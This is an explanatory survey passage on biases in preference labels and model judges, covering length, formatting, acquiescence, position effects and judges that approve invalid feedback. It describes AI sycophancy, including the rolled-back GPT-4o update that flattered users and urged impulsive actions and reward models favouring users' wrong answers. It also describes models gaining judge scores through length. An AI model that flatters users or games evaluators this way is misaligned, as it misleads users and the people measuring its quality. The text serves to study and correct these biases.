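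The WebGPT labels favour longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores follow length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most of the training pairs. The models became confident mostly on pairs where the longer response had won, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where it had lost. Length is an easy pattern to learn, and a model that has learned little else will rely on it heavily. Removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often did not reliably help. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score only fell from .67 to .62. On WebGPT it disappeared, but the reward model then picked the preferred answer just 52.6% of the time.

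Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. With prompted OpenAI models as judges, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text on both datasets, but won only 48% and 52% of the time. The researchers suspect that RLHF's penalty for diverging from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

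Length sometimes accounts for less of the gain. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The largest version's answers became 45% longer. Its win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points against GPT-4's usual answers and by 7.0 against GPT-4 answers of matching length, so most of the gain remained.

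Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, asked whether model judges favour length more than people do. They describe an earlier test in which repeating items in a list fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 over 90% of the time and GPT-4 less than 10%. That test has an obvious right answer. For ordinary answers, they used human choices as the standard, reasoning that a judge replacing annotators only has to agree with them. GPT-4 often agreed with people when they had chosen the longer response, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one.

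This pattern could appear even if the judge favors length no more than people do. Suppose people and a judge each choose the longer response 60% of the time, independently of each other. The judge will agree with people on 60% of the pairs where they chose the longer response, but on only 40% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. A fairer test compares how often people and judges choose the longer response on the same pairs.

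### Twelve judges compared with people

For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) started with 125 English instructions, including open questions, conversational requests and news articles to summarise. They translated 20 of these by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five language models answered every original and translated instruction, giving ten pairs of answers for each. Annotators rejected some pairs, leaving 2,205, of which 1,242 are in English.

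For each pair, one of 15 annotators decided which response was more relevant, more natural, more truthful, less harmful and better overall. Annotators could mark a tie on any criterion and wrote a reason for every decision. Each pair took 12 minutes on average, and a second person reviewed the result.

The 12 judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4-mini, three Llama models (3.3 70B, 3.1 70B and 3.1 8B) and three Qwen models (Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B). The results therefore describe an older generation of judges. Mikhailov and colleagues used newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, for editing and technical help.

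Each judge saw every pair in both orders. With a tie counted as half a choice for each response, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. Ten of the 12 judges favoured length more than people did. The gap was largest for GPT-4o-mini (11.3 points) and Llama 3.3 70B (9.9), and smaller for GPT-5 (3.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.8). The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were among three small models that often failed to give a readable verdict. Without those three, the average gap rises from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

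On overall quality, the excess was about zero (−0.2 points) when the lengths differed by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. It also varied by language. In Hindi, annotators chose the longer response 77% of the time, slightly more often than the judges did.

When the annotator called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of cases. This would be strong evidence of bias if the two responses were equally good, but some annotators may have called ties without looking hard for a difference. They called ties on naturalness for 95% of the French pairs and 2.5% of the Hindi pairs, and the responses are unlikely to have differed that much between the two languages. Each pair had only one annotator, so there is no way to check how often another person would have agreed.

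The separate criteria offer some evidence on the halo question, though Mikhailov and colleagues do not use them for that purpose.

| Criterion | People choose the longer response | Judges choose the longer response | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 65.4% | 66.8% | +1.4 |
| Naturalness | 59.4% | 65.9% | +6.5 |
| Truthfulness | 57.2% | 63.4% | +6.2 |
| Safety | 51.0% | 57.2% | +6.2 |
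| Overall quality | 67.8% | 71.0% | +3.2 |

Extra content could well make a response more relevant, which here meant completing the user's request, and judges and people favor length almost equally on relevance. It is harder to see why length would make a response safer or more truthful, since a longer response has more room for mistakes. Yet the judges' preference for length exceeds people's most on safety, truthfulness and naturalness. A halo effect would produce this pattern, with a good impression of a thorough answer spreading to qualities that thoroughness does not improve. The judges also gave all five verdicts in one reply, a format associated with a stronger halo effect in Sunkavalli's audit.

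Another possible explanation is that the judges avoided ties. People called ties on 94.6% of the safety comparisons, while the judges called far fewer. A judge that avoids ties has to choose on some basis, so even a weak preference for length will show up in its safety judgments.

Mikhailov and colleagues also warn that length and content vary together in their pairs. Soumik's padding test included three of the same judges, but their order differed between the two tests.

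| Judge | Excess over people, ordinary responses | Bias score, padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 points | +0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 points | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 points | +0.40 |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose longer responses more often than people did but did not favor padded ones, so it may give more weight than people do to real extra content. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for length was close to people's on ordinary responses, but it favored padded ones. The padding results are rough because they come from only 50 pairs, but they show that a single length-bias figure per judge can mislead.

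### Where length mattered little

Some model judges show hardly any preference for length. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained versions of a Llama model on labels from different groups of annotators, including one chosen by lottery to resemble the US population. GPT-5.2 then ranked five models' answers to 3,000 questions, five times per question. These rankings yield 149,290 pairs of answers, and the longer answer won in 53.7% of them.

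There were no human rankings to compare this with, so people might have chosen the longer answer more or less often than the judge did. The task was also unusual in two ways that could each have reduced the effect of length. The five models shared one base model, and each question tested a specific principle from a public list of rules for AI, which gave the judge a narrower standard than "better overall".

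A length bias can also leave a ranking of models almost unchanged. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken responses, and all of them preferred the longer response when people had rated two as equal. Their rankings of the systems still correlated above .9 with human rankings. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, and no system gained much more than the others from the bias. The bias distorts a leaderboard more when one developer's models write much longer answers than the rest. It is a bigger problem still in training, because a model trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to write longer answers.

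### Headings, bold text and lists

A judge can also see formatting without checking anything. Chatbots commonly use Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and bullet lists. Soumik gave the five judges pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and scored them in the same way as for length. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured Markdown by 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B by 0.40 and GPT-4o by 0.10. Every judge except Llama had a far stronger preference for Markdown than for length. The scores average over both orders, so position does not explain the preference for Markdown.

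Good formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. To see how much, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it on 53% of the same pairs, and the other four judges on 73% to 97%. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to measure the human rate precisely, but the most extreme judge exceeded it by 40 points. Because both versions had the same content, this result is also cleaner than most of those on length.

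### Removing length from a win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In the original version, developers could raise a model's score just by asking it for longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

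Their solution is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers. They fit a formula much like the Bradley–Terry formula with a length term:

P(model wins) = σ(m + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + h)

Here m is the model's advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge favours longer answers, and h adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The function tanh levels off towards 1, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra words have little further effect.

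For example, a model with m = 0.1 and φ = 0.66 whose answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of 0.66 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.66 × 0.76 ≈ 0.5. Ignoring h, its raw win rate is σ(0.1 + 0.5), about 65%. Controlling for length sets ΔL to zero, which removes the length term. The win rate falls to σ(0.1), about 52%, eliminating most of the model's apparent lead.

On the real benchmark, the baseline model's length-controlled win rate was 51.6% when told to be detailed and 41.9% when told to be concise, a much narrower range than without the length control. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models that wrote long answers fell eight. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, rose from .94 to .98. That comparison covered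 only 38 models, and the improvement just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

### When length control over-corrects

The correction assumes that the whole length term is bias. Suppose that in the example above, 0.3 of the 0.5 reflects useful content in the longer answers, and only 0.2 is a preference for length itself. A fair win rate would be σ(0.4), or about 60%. But because content and length rise together, the regression assigns the whole 0.5 to length, and the corrected win rate is still 52%.

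Hu and colleagues found a large over-correction of this kind. They gave GPT-4 three instructions about how to answer and compared both versions of the AlpacaEval win rate with human judgments.

| Instruction | Human win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

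In every row, the raw win rate is closer to the human win rate than the controlled one is. In the last row, people clearly preferred the new answers, but the controlled figure shows no improvement. This counts as over-correction only if the human judgments are the right standard. If those people were impressed by length, the correct figure could lie between the human and controlled figures.

Length control can also fail when a model's answers vary too little in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model always writes long answers, the data don't show how often its short answers would win, so its controlled win rate is an extrapolation that can be too high or too low.

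In an extreme case, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was appropriately low, at 3.7%. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Restricting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate.

Hu and colleagues prefer to match lengths before the comparison. They prepared GPT-4 reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and compared each response with a reference from its own range. Judge and human win rates then differed by only about one point. But matching gives a model no credit for writing long answers only when questions need them, and a reference answer stretched to 900 words may be worse than the same answer at 300.

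### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, faced the same problem with human voters. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, introduced style control that August. According to Arena, as the site is now called, the method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula: answer length and the numbers of Markdown headings, bold phrases and lists. On difficult prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place with ChatGPT-4o and lifted Llama 3.1 405B to third.

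Leaderboards have since extended the idea. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added a control for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models wrote more expressively. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), the Showdown leaderboard adjusts for length and Markdown, and also for loading time, which can affect a vote even though it isn't part of the answer. In February 2026, Arena released its ranking code as an open-source package.

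Style control is harder to interpret here than on AlpacaEval, because the votes come from the people whose preferences the leaderboard is meant to measure. A vote for a bulleted list may reflect a real preference, for example when the list makes a recipe easier to follow, and removing its effect then makes the ranking less faithful to what users want. Removing the effect is right when the list only makes a weak answer look organised. The regression fits one average coefficient per feature across both kinds of vote, so it will correct too much in some cases and too little in others.

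## Acquiescence, flattery and over-approving judges

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree or say yes regardless of the question's content. It depends on how the question is put, whereas length and formatting are features of the response being rated. A patient who ticks "agree" beside "The staff treated me with respect" may mean it, or may have ticked "agree" for every statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites a 1999 estimate by Krosnick that the effect is about 10%.

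Proposed causes of acquiescence include politeness, deference and low effort. Zena (2021) describes agreeing as a social skill that people learn because it makes them likeable, and notes that acquiescence is stronger when the person asking has higher status. Satisficing can produce the same answers, since "agree" is an acceptable reply that takes little thought.

Patients may have further reasons to be generous. *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)* (2026), a study of Syrian mental-health patients, notes that people who depend on a few services may hold back criticism for fear of losing access. *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria* (2025) found that interviewers had administered most of the surveys it reviewed, which may make honest criticism harder. But these motives push patients towards praise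 rather than agreement, so a patient who wants to please the staff will reject the statement "The staff were rude", which an acquiescent patient would accept.

Researchers therefore measure acquiescence with reversed statements:

excess agreement = P(agree with a statement) + P(agree with its opposite) − 1

Consistent respondents agree with exactly one of the two, so their excess is zero. If everyone agreed with everything, it would be 1.

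Dunsch, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, randomly assigned more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria to respond to either the usual positive statements or negative ones. With positive statements, 95% of patients appeared satisfied, compared with 87% with negative ones. On one question the gap was 19 percentage points.

If everyone else agreed with the negative statements, the excess is 8 points (95% + 13% − 100%). How far the usual 95% overstates satisfaction depends on what causes this excess. If 8% of patients agree with everything and the rest answer truthfully, about 95% of the truthful patients are satisfied (87 out of 92), and the usual figure is nearly right. If the wording instead raises agreement with the positive and negative statements by 4 points each, true satisfaction is 91%.

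Acquiescence can also be hard to find. Zena gave an online personality test to 703 people in the United States, whose answers averaged 0.34 on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Across 15 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I tell the truth" and "I tell a lot of lies", the average was only 0.03. Much of the apparent acquiescence came from people claiming desirable traits, which they may really have had. Zena suggests that people feel little pressure to agree in an anonymous online survey. Annotators who work through a web page also have no interviewer to please.

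Most preference labels cannot show acquiescence in this strict sense, because "Which response is better?" contains no statement to accept. Some survey designers avoid such statements for the same reason. *Patient Satisfaction Measurement* (2025) cites a review that recommends answer options specific to each question over agree–disagree scales. In AI labelling, acquiescence becomes possible when a person or a model judge answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this response correct?"

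### Models answering yes or no

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation for five survey biases in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023). To test for acquiescence, they reworded 176 two-option questions from an American opinion survey so that "yes" meant choosing the first option. A question about whether the country was more united or more divided became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…?" Six models moved significantly towards the suggested answer, by 2 to 19 points, and one moved 12 points away from it.

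On acquiescence alone, that looks fairly human. But no model matched the human pattern on all five biases, and misspellings that barely affect people changed the models' answers. Scrambling the letters inside words shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the acquiescence questions by 29 points, compared with 6 for the leading wording.

Braun objects that "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous because it is not always clear what "yes" means in reply. In a later test, similar phrasing greatly changed one model's answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on whether conclusions followed from statements about what is probable or possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of questions that began "Is it incorrect…" or "Is it invalid…". When the same questions began "Is it not correct…" or "Is it not valid…",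 it answered "yes" to 84.5%, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that…?" often invites agreement.

Braun used plainer wordings with five models and nine sets of mostly legal questions. One version offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, replacing the two options with a simple yes-or-no question raised the number of rejections by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

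Braun's English counts support only part of this conclusion. For the "disagree" question, the study compared the number of "no" answers with the number of rejections under the two-option wording, but answering "no" to that question means accepting the statement. Applying the reversed-statement measure to the same counts gives a different result.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Excess "yes" |
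|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +26 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +20 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +28 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +30 points |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −2 points |

Four of the five models answered "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five rejected the proposition more often under both wordings than when they chose between two options, which differs from favouring the word "no". The two-option wording always listed the accepting option first, so a position effect may have raised acceptance in that format. Confusion may also explain some of the excess "yes" answers, since "Do you disagree that…?" is awkward to answer.

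Newer results vary from model to model. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy when the right answer was "yes" and subtracted its accuracy when the right answer was "no". The difference was +84 points for the very small Qwen3 0.6B and −60 for Granite 3.2 8B. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored +10 and its Opus 4.7 scored −25. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance on both answers. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so these figures describe quick answers.

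*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, and found an excess of at most 6.6 points in either direction on its moral questions.

A model with only a small excess of "yes" answers may still be biased, because preferences about the word "yes", its position on the page and the affirmative verdict can offset one another. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the three in 1.35 million trials with ten models. Some versions of each question reversed the order of the answers, and others replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning favoured the word "no" (−0.70 on a scale from −1 to +1) and the option printed last (−0.21). With neutral labels, it showed no clear preference for the affirmative verdict.

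GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word (−0.03), so it would have passed a standard reversed-question test. With neutral labels, it still favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. This effect resembles human acquiescence more than any other in these studies, because it persists when the words and their order change. Huang adds that the model was not agreeing with a user, since no user had expressed a view.

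### Agreement with the user in preference labels

Agreement with a user's opinion is a separate effect. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on everyday choices, such as which of two names to give a cat. Stating a preference first ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?") raised the rate of "yes" by 24 points on average, and 105 of the 106 models agreed more. But adding "right?" to the suggestion lowered agreement by an average of 7 points compared with a neutral question, with the largest drops among newer models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less when the user added "right?" and 48 points more when the user stated a preference. A test that used only "right?" would have found no sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy) in this model.

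Models could learn this behaviour from preference labels if people prefer responses that agree with them. Satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness. David Evans, a co-author of the Nigerian study, points out on the World Bank's blog that patients may not like to hear hard truths, so even a perfectly accurate measure of their satisfaction would be an incomplete measure of care. Reversing the survey's statements would not help, because such patients are answering honestly.

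Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula much like Bradley–Terry, with one coefficient per feature, to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. But people also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

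A 6-point advantage turns an even 50% into 56%, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.24. Training can enlarge such a lead. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a user's mistake 20% of the time and correcting it 80%, and agreement scores 0.24 higher. In theory, RLHF multiplies the starting odds of agreeing by exp(0.24 / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold and the model agrees 73% of the time. An extra reward of 0.24 for correct answers would cancel this effect. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that sycophancy grows when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring responses.

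Agreement is often appropriate, as when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. A model judge graded the validity of users' claims in three human preference datasets and rated how strongly each response supported them, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

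| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets. When the two responses differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures are not adjusted for length or warmth, so they may overstate the effect of agreement.

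The results weaken the idea that annotators simply like flattery. People often preferred agreement where it was warranted, and the size of the preference depended on the dataset. The exception is invalid moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters clearly favoured validation. Arena voters bring their own questions, while the HH-RLHF annotators were crowdworkers who had to imagine themselves in the user's place. People may be more reluctant to hear that they are wrong about their own problems, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to establish that.

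Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may rightly reward agreement and still teach a model to agree in general. Some reward models also favour users' mistakes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, it favoured the wrong suggestion between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the question set.

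Model judges can introduce the same pressure through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". They then trained a small Llama model against each value's rubric, and against one that rewarded its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that rewarded the values and 36.9% with those that rewarded the opposites. They had picked values likely to produce the effect, and with 20 randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions.

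### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April because it was too sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, May 2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users can favour agreeable responses. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

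OpenAI's usual tests did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. OpenAI wrote that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed, and it published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The failure of the user trial is easier to explain. If people like being agreed with, a trial that measures whether they like the new model will have the same bias as their ratings and so cannot reveal it.

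### Judges that approve wrong work

A model judge can also be too agreeable when no user has expressed an opinion. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied this with 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback to help the students fix them, and the same models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts checked all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because the advice was wrong or referred to code that was not in the program.

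Most of the 14 judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate) but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate). Jain and colleagues call this combination agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges.

Overall accuracy hides the problem because only 7.5% of the feedback is invalid. A judge that correctly classifies 96% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback is right about 90.7% of the time, while approving everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

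The bias also hides changes in quality. If a model's real precision, the share of its feedback that is valid, is g, the share that a judge approves is

P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR),

where TPR is the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate. The first term covers valid feedback that the judge accepts, and the second covers invalid feedback that it fails to reject. With rates of 96% and 25%, the result is:

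| Real precision | Valid and approved | Invalid but approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 88.8% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| 60% | 57.6% | 30.0% | 87.6% |

Real precision falls by 32.5 points, but the approval rate falls by only about 7. A developer who saw the approval rate fall from 94% to 88% might not realise that the share of invalid feedback had risen from about 8% to 40%.

A judge can have a high approval rate because it looks for mistakes and misses them, rather than because of anything like politeness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. Assuming that the judges' impressions follow bell curves of equal width, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about 1.1 for ability,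 where zero means guessing. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid feedback and catches 25% of the invalid feedback scores almost exactly the same. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more willing to say no than such a judge, but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

The instructions may also have encouraged approval. The prompt described the feedback as a teaching assistant's, and the only example judgment it spelled out was "valid", though it also included a warning that feedback might be invalid. Jain and colleagues did not test other descriptions, so their results cannot show whether the judges were deferring to the teaching assistant's apparent authority.

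When a judge compares two responses, a general readiness to approve cancels out, as severity does, but an inability to spot the mistake in one of them does not.

### Giving a minority a veto, or modelling the bias

A majority vote among the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the judges approve too readily. Jain and colleagues did better with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

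The researchers compared the methods by their largest error in estimating a model's precision. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points. About 10% of the judgments were missing or unusable, mostly because of formatting errors. With those gaps, the majority vote was off by 14.8 points. Repairing many of the gaps reduced its error to 4.8 points, and the minority veto was off by 2.8. Setting the veto's threshold of four votes required human-checked data, and another task might need a different threshold. The veto still let through more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

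The second remedy leaves the judges' bias in place and estimates its size. With 14 models writing feedback and 14 judging it, there are 196 approval rates. The formula above can predict all of them from 42 unknowns: a precision for each writer, and a true positive rate and a true negative rate for each judge. A regression searches for the values that best fit the approval rates.

The approval rates alone are not enough, because good feedback rated by strict judges can look like worse feedback rated by lenient ones. Without human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. Jain and colleagues anchored it to human-checked feedback from some of the models and tested it on the others. With checked feedback from one model, it matched the best voting method. With checked feedback from five, its error on the remaining model fell to 1.2 points.

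Once a judge's two rates are known, its approval rate can be converted back into real precision:

g = (P − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

This conversion is sensitive to errors in the rates. For the judge in the example, an approval rate of 87.6% gives a precision of 60%. If its true negative rate were 20% instead of 25%, the same approval rate would give a precision of 47.5%. At an approval rate of 94.4%, the same error in the true negative rate would change the estimate by only about two points. The six human-checked models had precisions between 86.5% and 95.4%, so the test did not cover the low precisions where errors in the rates matter most. The method also assumes that a judge catches the same share of mistakes whichever model made them.

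The regression estimates how much of a model's feedback is invalid, but it doesn't identify which items are invalid. This estimate is enough to choose between two models, but a developer who trains on the judge's individual verdicts would still reward the invalid feedback that the judge approved.

All of this evidence comes from one task, feedback on beginners' programs, where experts can usually tell whether a comment is right. The study did not cover more subjects because checking the five additional models took about 200 hours of human work. Its judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may catch more mistakes. Measuring a judge's true negative rate would be harder on tasks where experts themselves disagree.

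## Order effects and position bias

Survey answers also depend on the order of the answer options, the questions that came before, and how long the respondent has been answering. Each of these effects has a counterpart in preference labelling. Researchers have mostly measured the counterpart to option order, called position bias, which means favouring a response because of where it appears.

### Options on a card and options over the telephone

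Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked for the three most desirable. A third of the respondents got the list in reverse order. Good manners was chosen by 26.4% of people when it was first on the list and by 10.1% when it was last, and its rank among the qualities chosen fell from fifth to eleventh. The share choosing "being considerate of others" rose from 24.9% to 39.5% when the reversal moved it from eleventh on the list to third. The percentages for qualities near the middle of the list hardly changed.

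According to the theory behind the experiment, people who read a list favour its start for several reasons. The first options set the standard for judging the rest. They also get more thought, because by the end of the list the reader is still thinking about earlier options. The extra thought helps them because people mostly think of reasons to choose an option, not reasons to reject it. People who satisfice, meaning they take any acceptable answer, can also stop at the first one they find. As the theory predicted, the effect was strongest among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies.

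When an interviewer reads the options aloud, respondents should favor the last one. Hearing the second option interrupts any thought about the first, while respondents can think about the last option during the pause that follows, when it is still fresh in memory. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook et al., 2007) pooled 548 two-option experiments from Gallup telephone polls. On average, people chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when they heard it last. The last option gained significantly in 19.2% of the experiments and the first in 1.8%, while the rest showed no significant effect. The effect was larger when the question was hard to understand or the options were whole sentences.

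Survey research is not a firm basis for predicting which of the two responses should benefit from its position. An annotator usually reads the responses, which suggests an advantage for the first. But two long chatbot answers take much more reading than 13 short phrases on a card, and by the end of the second answer the annotator may have forgotten parts of the first. That is closer to the telephone case and would favor the second.

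### Earlier questions and long tasks

A hospital patient who has just answered a question about waiting times will probably have the wait in mind when rating the visit as a whole. Earlier answers can also influence later ones when an annotator answers several questions about one pair of responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored both responses on helpfulness and four other attributes, then chose between them. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 may feel bound to choose the one with the 4. The choices correlate at .90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who scored and compared at different times, often contradicted their own scores. However, the two studies used different measures and different data, so they don't prove anything about question order.

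A model judge retains nothing between calls, so earlier questions can influence it only if they are in the same prompt, as when Sunkavalli's judges scored several criteria in one reply.

A long task can affect ratings in two ways. A rater's standards may drift with fatigue or practice, and an average response may look good after several bad ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Holbrook and colleagues found that respondents favoured the last option more in questions that came after many others, as one would expect if tired respondents satisfice more. Annotators have more reason to tire than these respondents, who were answering telephone polls, because annotation is more repetitive. Drift and contrast distort single scores most, because in a comparison the rater judges both responses by the same shifted standard, though a tired annotator may still rely more on position. If a model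 judge receives each pair in a separate call, the pairs it has already judged should not affect its verdicts.

### How far people favour a position

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotators collectively preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. In the rest, their ratings averaged out to no preference. With more than 7,000 pairs, a gap of 5.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

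Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have preferred the second response because they read it last, or because stronger models produced it more often. The helpfulness scores show a similar gap, with the second response ahead in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Although scoring does not require a choice between positions, annotators saw both responses as they scored, so a fresher memory of the second could have raised its score too. Showing the same pairs in reverse order would distinguish the two explanations.

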